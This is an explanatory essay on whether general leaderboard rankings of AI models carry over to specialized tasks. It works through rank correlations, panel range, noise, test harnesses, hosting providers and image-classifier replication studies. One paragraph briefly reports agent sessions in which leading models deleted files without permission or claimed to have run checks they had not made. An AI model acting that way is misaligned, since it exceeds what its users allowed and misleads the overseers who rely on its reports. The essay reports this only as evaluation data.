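# Do general leaderboard rankings predict how models rank on unusual, specialized tasks?

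## What it means for a ranking to carry over

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public list that orders models by their score on one benchmark or their average score on several. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the basic method, which splits data into a training set that developers can use however they like and a test set used to rank their models. Researchers have worked this way since the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks started as a tool for funding decisions, and researchers now judge a new algorithm largely by whether it beats the best previous score on one.

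Companies and private users also use leaderboards to choose a model at or near the top for their own work, which may resemble the leaderboard's tasks closely, loosely or not at all. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes enterprises using test scores to decide which system to deploy, and adds that a test on which every leading model scores above 90% is of little use to them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole purpose of a leaderboard is to inform such decisions. If so, a leaderboard's value depends on how well its ranking matches the models' ranking on work outside it.

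Text Arena is a current general leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one, so the tasks are whatever people choose to ask. On 22 November 2026, the company that runs it ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, this 25-point gap means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 54 times in 100.

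Other general leaderboards average many tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The firm also tests models on legal work, health advice, vision and languages other than English, but leaves those results out of the index. It warns that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". A hospital that picks a model by its index rank relies on an average that omits the firm's health tests. Epoch AI, a research group that fits scores from many benchmarks to a single scale of general capability, cautions that a highly specialized model can score low on this scale and still be very capable in its own domain.

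### Four kinds of distance

A user's tasks can differ from a leaderboard's in at least four ways. Much of the disagreement about whether rankings "transfer" comes from people who have different ways in mind.

The smallest change is new data for the same task, such as photographs of the same kinds of object from another source or new questions on the same school subject. This is a mild distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it handles in use. According to *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, practitioners mostly "expect (or hope)" that a model that does well on one dataset for a task will do well on others. Rankings can still change. Developers train language models on huge crawls of the internet, so some models may have trained on material close to the old test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed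 harder for the exam, an advantage that new questions remove.

A model's rank can carry over to a specialized subject but not to a different task within that subject. ML Foundations' lecture slides on benchmarks treat transfer to new test data and transfer to new learning problems as separate questions, and a model could pass on one and fail on the other. When Arena counts only the Text Arena votes on software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon is still first, by one point, though those prompts supply about a third of all the votes, so some agreement is built in. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers the same field but ranks 69 models as agents, meaning systems that work through a job in many steps with tools, using about a million sessions of real coding work. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on that list, and Gemini 4 Carbon is seventh.

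Some tasks, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by trial and error, are unlike anything in a model's training. Outsiders can seldom be sure which tasks these are, because they do not know what the training data contained. A general index may separate models poorly on such tasks. In August 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that three models were nearly tied on the Artificial Analysis index, with Claude Opus 5 at 61, Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Opus 5 had its widest margin on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments.

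Finally, the user may care about a different property, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays within its permissions. The ranking can then differ from the leaderboard's even when the tasks are identical, because the score measures conduct rather than success. In the autumn of 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index for 27 models, based on 90,000 agent sessions in which even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, but only Claude Opus 5.5 was also among the first fifteen on the Text Arena list of 22 November.

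These distances do not fall into a clear order. Patel and colleagues, who study agents for industrial maintenance, class a move between types of machine as a moderate shift, such as ranking agents on chillers and then using them on hydraulic pumps. They class reworded versions of the same scenarios as the strongest shift, such as renaming "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06" or adding irrelevant details. Under the scheme above, the reworded scenarios are only new data for the same task. The label on a shift is a weak guide to how well a ranking carries over, so this needs to be measured in each case.

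### Scores, order and winner

The claim that a leaderboard carries over to a user's task can mean that the scores carry over, so a model with 90% on the leaderboard will get about 90% on the task. It can mean that the order carries over, so the better of two models on the leaderboard is also better on the task, whatever their scores. Or it can mean only that the top model on the leaderboard is also the top model on the task. The invented numbers below, for five models on a leaderboard and on three possible tasks, show how some of these claims can hold while others fail.

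| Model | Leaderboard | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 58 | 84 | 70 |
| B | 84 | 49 | 89 | 40 |
| C | 79 | 43 | 80 | 45 |
| D | 71 | 31 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 17 | 61 | 55 |

On Task 1, every model loses between 32 and 43 points, but the order stays the same. Model A is still the best choice, though it falls far short of the nine in ten correct answers someone might have expected. On Task 2, the average stays at 76.8 and no model moves by more than six points, but B overtakes A. On Task 3, A stays first but the order of the other four is reversed, so a buyer who finds A too expensive and picks the leaderboard's runner-up gets the worst of the five.

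Scores carry over least well of the three because they depend on how hard the test is. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in an earlier version of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below, although no model had become worse. Hardt argues that rankings carry over much better, replicating "to a surprising degree" while accuracy figures fail to replicate even between similar datasets. His evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, and he does not extend the claim to leaderboards that average many tasks for language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders.

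The winner is a special case because it depends only on the comparison at the top, where the gaps are often smallest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes performance as converging at the frontier, and a one-point lead, like that of Claude Opus 5 above, can vanish on almost any change of test. How much a change of winner hurts the user depends on how far the chosen model then falls behind the best one. Patel and colleagues set separate conditions for the order and the top of the list in their thesis that leaderboards mislead. The first is a rank correlation below 0.85 under at least two of their three shifts. The second is that the leading three systems drop out of the first five in at least a tenth of trials.

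### Two measures of agreement

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree, from -1 when one is the exact reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. The set of models a study compares is its panel, and a correlation means little without a description of that panel.

Spearman's ρ works from the ranks. Number the n models from 1 to n on each test, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. Where no models tie, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* gives

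ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ works from pairs. A panel of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair either stands in the same order on both tests or forms a reversal, in which the model that is ahead on one test is behind on the other. With C pairs in the same order and D reversals, the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* comes to

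τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

On Arena's lists of 22 November, for example, five models appear at the same settings in the top 15 of both Text Arena and the Coding Index. The table shows each model's place on the full lists, then its rank among the five.

| Model | Place, text | Place, coding | Rank, text | Rank, coding | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
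| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. For τ, the ten pairs are:

| Pair | Ahead on text | Ahead on coding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon, Neon | Carbon | Neon | reversal |
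| Carbon, Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Opus 5.5 | reversal |
| Carbon, Fable 5.2 | Carbon | Fable 5.2 | reversal |
| Carbon, Fable 5.1 | Carbon | Carbon | same |
| Neon, Opus 5.5 | Neon | Neon | same |
| Neon, Fable 5.2 | Neon | Fable 5.2 | reversal |
| Neon, Fable 5.1 | Neon | Neon | same |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | reversal |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | same |
| Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | same |

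Five of the ten pairs of models are in the same order in chat and coding, and five are reversed, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 5)/10 = 0. For these five models, knowing which of two ranks higher in chat doesn't help predict which ranks higher in coding. Yet three of the five kept their rank, and all five reversals come from Carbon and Fable 5.2 changing places.

Little more can be concluded from the figure. Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 have the same rounded rating on Text Arena, and if they swapped places there, ρ would drop to −0.3. Arena also lists Neon's coding result as preliminary. All five models are near the top of both lists, and such a narrow range of ability tends by itself to lower a rank correlation. Chance also matters, since the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the variance of ρ for two unrelated orderings as 1/(n − 1), which for five models is a standard deviation of 0.5.

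τ is the easier of the two coefficients to interpret in practice. The share of pairs that are reversed is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means one pair in ten is reversed and a τ of 0.6 means one in five. ρ has no such direct interpretation, and it gives more weight to large changes in rank because it squares the differences. For example, if two separate pairs of neighbours swap places in a ranking of five models, two pairs are reversed, τ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.8. If the third model jumps to first instead, the number of reversals and τ stay the same, but ρ is 0.7.

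Neither ρ nor τ gives first place extra weight. On the invented Task 2, ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8, which are high by most standards, but the leaderboard's top model does not come first. On Task 3 it does come first, even though ρ is 0 and τ is −0.2.

Patel and colleagues used ρ to compare public and hidden rankings in a competition where 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, ρ was 0.69 across 20 teams, so much of the order carried over even though hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones. On the execution track, ρ was −0.13 across 13 teams. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, which includes both a strong tendency to reverse and moderate agreement, and Patel and colleagues treat the result as no more than suggestive.

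## What a rank correlation can hide: the range of models, noise and the test harness

The planning and execution correlations from Patel and colleagues' competition are hard to compare. The execution ranking may not have held on the hidden tasks because they differed from the public ones. But the correlation could be the same if the teams on that track had similar abilities, or if chance decided the order of many of them. Language models add a further complication because the software around a model also affects its score.

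### How the range of models sets the correlation

Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of two parts. One part reflects general ability and is the same on both tests. The other part belongs to a single test, such as a knack for its subject or format, and has nothing to do with the model's general ability or its knack for the other test. Call the variance of the shared part across the panel G and the variance of each test-specific part E. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it grows as the models spread out.) The shared part is all that the two scores have in common, so their covariance is G. Each score has variance G + E. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

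r = G / (√(G + E) × √(G + E)) = G / (G + E)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between scores on the two tests. If the scores follow a bell curve, Spearman's ρ nearly equals r, and the share of pairs of models that the two tests put in opposite order is arccos(r)/π. The table applies both formulas to three invented panels.

| Panel | G | E | Correlation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new models together | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 14% of pairs |
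| Models of middling spread | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% of pairs |
| The top few models alone | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 44% of pairs |

All three rows use the same tests and differ only in which models are included. That change takes the correlation from 0.9, which seems high enough to trust the leaderboard, to 0.2, where the order of two models on the leaderboard predicts their order on the task only slightly better than a coin toss.

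The last row applies to someone choosing among the current leaders, while most published correlations come from panels nearer the first. In this set-up, each point by which one model leads another on the leaderboard predicts a lead of r points on the user's task, which is 0.9 points in the wide panel and 0.2 among the leaders. The leaderboard therefore gives little indication of which leader is better at the task, but the choice still matters. The leaders' test-specific strengths vary as much as other models' do, and two leaders picked at random differ on the user's task by about a third as much as two models picked at random from the wide panel.

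The calculation assumes that E is as large among the leaders as in the whole panel. If the top models also have similar strengths, the correlation falls by less, and with G and E both at 0.25 it would be 0.5. Data in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) suggest that the leaders' strengths still differ a good deal. Across 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026, the correlation was 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The top five coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench but 9.1 points apart on GPQA. On Amin's fitted line, a 1.3-point lead in coding corresponds to a lead of about 0.7 points in science, so the coding order of these five could explain very little of their spread in science. Choosing the five models with the best coding scores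 guarantees that those scores are close together, but a buyer who takes a shortlist from the top of a leaderboard selects models in the same way.

When a panel of models falls into clear tiers, two rankings can correlate very highly even if they disagree about the order within each tier. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something, compared two rankings of the same 12 models, one of them based on real changes, and found a ρ of 0.92. The same five models led both rankings and the same three trailed. If the top five, middle four and bottom three had stayed in their tiers but been shuffled at random within them, ρ would still have averaged 0.88. Most models moved by at most one rank, so the agreement within tiers was probably better than random, but a reader couldn't tell that from the 0.92 alone.

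### Epoch AI's matrix of benchmarks

Epoch AI computed Spearman correlations between language benchmarks from its own collection of results, and the median across pairs is 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found that pairs from different categories correlated nearly as strongly as pairs from the same one.

The page that presents the matrix gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one paragraph swaps the median correlations within and between categories. The short version in Epoch AI's newsletter, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives the correct figures of 15 benchmarks and a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories.

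Epoch AI also correlated each benchmark with its composite index, the single scale of general capability. The median correlation was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of this agreement is built in, because each benchmark is an input to the index. Even so, at least one benchmark reached only 0.46, and a specialized task outside the index would not have its correlation raised in this way.

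Two features of the matrix limit what a buyer can conclude from it. Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, and with so few, chance can change ρ a lot. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Its example is METR's Time Horizons, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks may well rank some models differently in a window this narrow.

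The formula gives a rough idea of how much the warning matters. A correlation of 0.73 means that G is 2.7 times E. If the spread in shared ability among the leading models is half that of the full panel, G falls to a quarter and the correlation to about 0.40. At a third of the spread, the correlation is about 0.23. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the matrix mixes panels of very different widths, but they show how 0.73 could be accurate and still be of little use for choosing between first and third place.

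### When a narrower panel reverses the relationship

A narrow range of models alone can shrink a correlation to zero but can't make it negative, because G/(G + E) is never below zero. Yet correlations in some real subsets are negative. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which scored open models on six benchmarks, including MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. The correlation between MATH and MuSR was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188.

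Sha and Zhao attribute the flip to model size. Larger models do better on both tests, and across the full list this outweighs everything else. Inside the subset, models that were better at MATH tended to be worse at MuSR. The formula can accommodate this if the test-specific parts are allowed a covariance C of their own:

r = (G + C) / (G + E)

With E = 1 and C = −0.5, the wide panel with G = 9 still gives a correlation of 0.85, which hides the trade-off. With G = 0.25, the correlation is −0.2. A trade-off could come from developers focusing on different skills, and Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does find one large general component and a weaker, borderline second one that seems to favour agentic work over vision and maths.

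Averaging the tests doesn't solve this problem. Sha and Zhao prove that within the 188-model subset, no positively weighted average of MATH and MuSR can correlate above 0.42 with both. On the full list, the model with the best plain average over the six benchmarks was in the top tenth on MATH, but 440 models ranked above it.

Some pairs of tests stay strongly correlated when the set of models changes. BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, an exam across 14 academic subjects, correlated at 0.96 on the full list of models and between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of seven subgroups. In the formula, E is so small for this pair that even a modest G far exceeds it. The range of models therefore matters most when two tests are only loosely related, as a general leaderboard and a specialized task usually are.

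### Noise

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and the error in it lowers the correlation between two tests whatever the panel. The reliability of a test, R, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the models. It equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the true ones, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) set out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. If the errors on two tests are independent, they add to the variance of each test and nothing to the covariance, which leads to the standard formula for attenuation:

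observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂)

Two tests with a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 will have an observed correlation of about 0.57. If two tests measure exactly the same thing but each has a reliability of 0.4, their observed correlation will be 0.4.

Noise does its damage through pairs of models that are close together. Suppose one model would answer 78% of all questions of a certain kind correctly and another 76%, and that two separate tests each draw 198 such questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. On one test, the weaker model comes out ahead about 32% of the time. The tests disagree whenever this happens on exactly one of them, which is about 43% of the time. A study comparing the two lists would then record a reversal, although the better model is the same on both. If the two models are exactly equal, the tests disagree half the time. Cutting the chance of a wrong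 order on a single test to 5% would take about 2,400 questions. (The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent. When both answer the same questions, some of the luck cancels and the figures improve.)

Errors of this size are realistic. For *why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and sampling settings and got averages from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs with an unchanged set-up varied as much. The same model's score can therefore vary by six points on this test, so some of the 9.1-point spread in Amin's top five is probably noise.

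Many leaderboards print a confidence interval beside each score. When two models' intervals overlap heavily, the data don't show which is better, but a ranked list still puts one above the other, and ρ and τ are then calculated as if that order were certain. The tie between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 on Text Arena was one such case. One remedy is to count only the pairs that both tests separate clearly. This removes most false reversals but also most pairs of close rivals, so the result measures agreement on the easy comparisons. Someone deciding between two close rivals would be better off treating them as tied.

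A correlation should also be reported with an interval. *RehearsalBench* provides one by redrawing the real company changes at random, with repeats, 2,000 times and recomputing ρ each time. The 95% interval around the 0.92 runs from 0.50 to 0.92. None of it lies above 0.92 because a correlation that close to the maximum can fall much further than it can rise. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowers ρ to 0.73. A separate test of whether the 12 models' scores on the real changes differed from one another gave p = 0.07, so the scores barely separated the models.

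Low agreement between two tests can come from noise, from a narrow panel or from tests that measure different things, and the correlation alone can't distinguish these causes. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, tried to separate them by changing the panel. They tested ten leading language models with ten tools that audit for gender bias about occupations. They measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For the eight usable tools and the nine models that all eight could score, W was 0.07, no better than chance. Most of the tools were very noisy on this panel, so their disagreement is weak evidence that they measure different things.

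Guey and colleagues then added six older or smaller models. The reliability of one tool, which examines the descriptions of people that a model writes, rose from 0.39 to 0.71, as expected if the ten leading models had been too alike for it to separate. Agreement between the tools should also have risen if they measured the same thing, but it did not. For the six tools that covered both groups, W was 0.13 across all sixteen models and 0.11 among the six weaker models alone. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tools probably measure different kinds of bias. In the formula, G between them would then be close to zero however wide the panel. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it looks, because they did not run their two most reliable tools on the added models, and the reliability of the other tools rose much less than the first tool's, from 0.11 to 0.22 in one case. Still, the experiment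 is a useful check on the range argument, because a wide panel produces high correlations only where the tests measure something in common.

### A rank belongs to a model and its harness

A leaderboard lists models by name but scores each one together with its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and settings during the test. The harness for a multiple-choice exam is little more than a prompt, but when an agent works through a task in many steps, the harness determines what the model can see and remember at each step.

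ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, is an extreme case. Agents play simple puzzle games without instructions and have to work out the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 29 July 2026) traces much of the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost the record of its early moves.

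OpenAI then ran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model also suggest that the harness can lower scores. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Changing the reasoning effort setting moved the score between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only between 96.7%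 and 99.9% with the adapter.

Choices like these can change the order of models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Claude Fable 5.2 in first place under the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so Fable 5.2 could at best tie it. Gemini 4 Argon rose to 97.5%, which narrowed its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra from 20.5 points to 2.5. A correlation between ARC-AGI-3 and another test would therefore depend heavily on which harness's scores the researcher used.

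ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is right. ARC Prize kept its Standard harness minimal and identical for every company so that differences in score would come from the models, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that people use models with the settings switched on. Epoch AI cautions that fitting a custom harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test and makes models hard to compare. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The adapter scores are more relevant to a company that will use a developer's own product, while the Standard scores are probably more relevant to one that builds its own agent software and swaps models in and out.

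Coding tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Amin's five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other, and Amin took most of the scores from developers' own reports, which may have used different harnesses. The harnesses could easily have affected the order of those five more than the models did.

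### The same model from different providers

Even with the same model and harness, the score can depend on which company hosts the model. Many companies host the same open model and sell access to it through an API. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and kept everything else constant. Scores differed by provider for every model. For GLM-4.6, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports accuracy of around 80% through Together and Fireworks and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

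Most of the causes Epoch AI found were mundane. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or truncated answers, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning effort setting, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it does not normally do for the results it publishes. The low scores therefore reflect broken service as much as weak answers. Customers of those providers would run into the same failures, though, and a leaderboard that used a better provider would not show them.

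Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Release bugs tend to disappear with time, but independent testers want to score a new model as soon as possible, which is also when buyers are most likely to be looking at it.

### Why more tasks may not help

A longer test is often not the right fix for an unreliable agent leaderboard, though it was for the 78% and 76% models above. Hardy and colleagues studied this with 22 agent benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. The first nine supplied 29,923 task attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

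They split the variation in results into sources. Let M be the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from models doing better or worse on particular tasks, H the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and V whatever is left. With t tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

R = M / (M + T/t + H/h + V/(t × h))

Adding tasks shrinks T/t and V/(t × h) towards zero but doesn't change H/h, so R can't exceed M/(M + H/h). If M and H are equal, this limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four, however many tasks the benchmark has.

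In the data, H was often large. Even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Only two of the nine benchmarks could pass 0.75 by adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree between two harnesses. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research results. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for the 0.151 runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

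The same leaderboards are much more reliable when they rank combinations of model and harness. Reliability on the nine benchmarks was between 0.935 and 0.994 for these complete systems, against 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. A harness that happens to suit a model adds noise to a comparison of models, but it is a legitimate advantage for someone who will run that exact pair. A buyer who installs the listed system can therefore trust its place on that benchmark's list fairly well, at least for tasks of the same kind, but one who puts the model into other software is relying on the much lower reliability for models alone.

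The harness can also inflate agreement between tests. If one organization runs two benchmarks in the same harness, a model that suits the harness scores higher on both. This gain enters the shared part G and raises the correlation, but it won't carry over when the user runs the model in their own software.

Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, because each benchmark favours different models and these advantages average out. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but they estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark, for $8,144, would reach a reliability of about 0.71.

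They also tested whether separating lasting ability from harness and benchmark effects gives a ranking that carries over better. On four agent benchmarks that they had left out of the estimation, Kendall's τ averaged 0.46 for a plain average of the scores and 0.79 for their estimate of each model's lasting ability. Three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models and have very wide intervals. On the fourth, SWE-bench Verified with 20 models, τ rose from 0.57 to 0.77, which cuts the share of reversed pairs from about 22% to 12%.

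## Image classifiers on new pictures of the same kinds of object

Image classifiers are the simplest models for checking whether a ranking carries over to new data. A classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, so the harness hardly matters, and researchers can train and test thousands of models for a single study. In the standard benchmark, ImageNet, models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with ten classes of tiny images. By 2019 developers had tuned their models against the same test pictures from both benchmarks for almost ten years, and many suspected that the scores partly reflected familiarity with those pictures.

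### Rebuilding the test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by recreating the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, from around the same years, and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels, as the original team had. For CIFAR-10, they drew new pictures from the larger collection behind the original set, and two graduate students did the labelling that paid students had done before. The new sets held 10,000 and 2,000 pictures respectively, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

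Every model did worse on the new pictures. The drops were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the top model's loss was worth about five years of progress. The order hardly changed. These are the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues single out from a list of more than 60:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
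| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The top model changed, but PNASNet and NASNet-A have the same rounded score on the new pictures, and each score is uncertain by almost a point either way. On CIFAR-10 the original leader stayed first, and none of the seven models in the equivalent table moved more than two places.

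Recht and colleagues considered three reasons for the lower scores. Chance could explain a drop of a point or two with 10,000 pictures, but not eleven. If developers had fitted their models to the old test pictures, the newest models, which had been through the most rounds of tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least. On CIFAR-10 a straight line fits the results:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

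On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test came with 1.69 extra points on the new one. On ImageNet, it came with 1.11. The remaining explanation for the lower scores on the new tests is that the new pictures were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates. Years of reusing the old tests had not noticeably distorted the ranking, even on CIFAR-10, which took so little computing power that many research groups could tune models on it.

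### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far this pattern extends beyond careful replicas. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and tested each one on held-out pictures from its training source and on pictures from a different source. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the second set against its accuracy on the first.

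Before plotting, they put both accuracies through the probit transform. It converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Raw percentages can't follow one straight line over their whole range because they stop at 0 and 100. The CIFAR-10 line above, for example, gives a negative accuracy for any model that scored below 43% on the old test. Transformed values have no limits, and Miller and colleagues found that they fit a line much more closely. The transform doesn't change rankings, since a higher accuracy always gives a higher value.

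If every dot lay exactly on a rising line, the two tests would rank the models identically, however far the scores fell. Two models can swap places only when their scatter around the line is bigger than the gap between them. The usual measure of scatter is R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the line accounts for. The last column below gives the share of reversed pairs, calculated from R² with the arccos formula from the previous section. This calculation assumes that the transformed scores follow a bell curve.

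| Training pictures | Shifted pictures | Models | R² | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new set | 219 | 0.996 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' new set | 1,060 | 0.995 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 8% |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 | 4% |
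| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 | 11% |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 24% |

The models in these panels vary very widely in accuracy, which raises the R² and lowers the share of reversed pairs. A group of models with a tenth of the ImageNet panel's spread and the same scatter would have an R² of about 0.71, and about 18% of its pairs would be reversed.

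Developers' ordinary choices rarely moved a model off the line. On CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the settings or cutting the training set to as little as 1% of its size moved models along the line, and R² stayed at 0.99. Pretraining on other data sometimes did move models off it. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from more angles than a fixed camera does, which would help with cameras in new positions. On satellite pictures, which are all taken from straight above, the pretrained models stayed on the common line.

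When models fall on two lines on the chart, a model on the higher line can beat one on the lower line on the new pictures, even if it scored worse on the original test. Benchmark accuracy alone can therefore mislead a buyer comparing models with very different training data.

### A model that predicts the line

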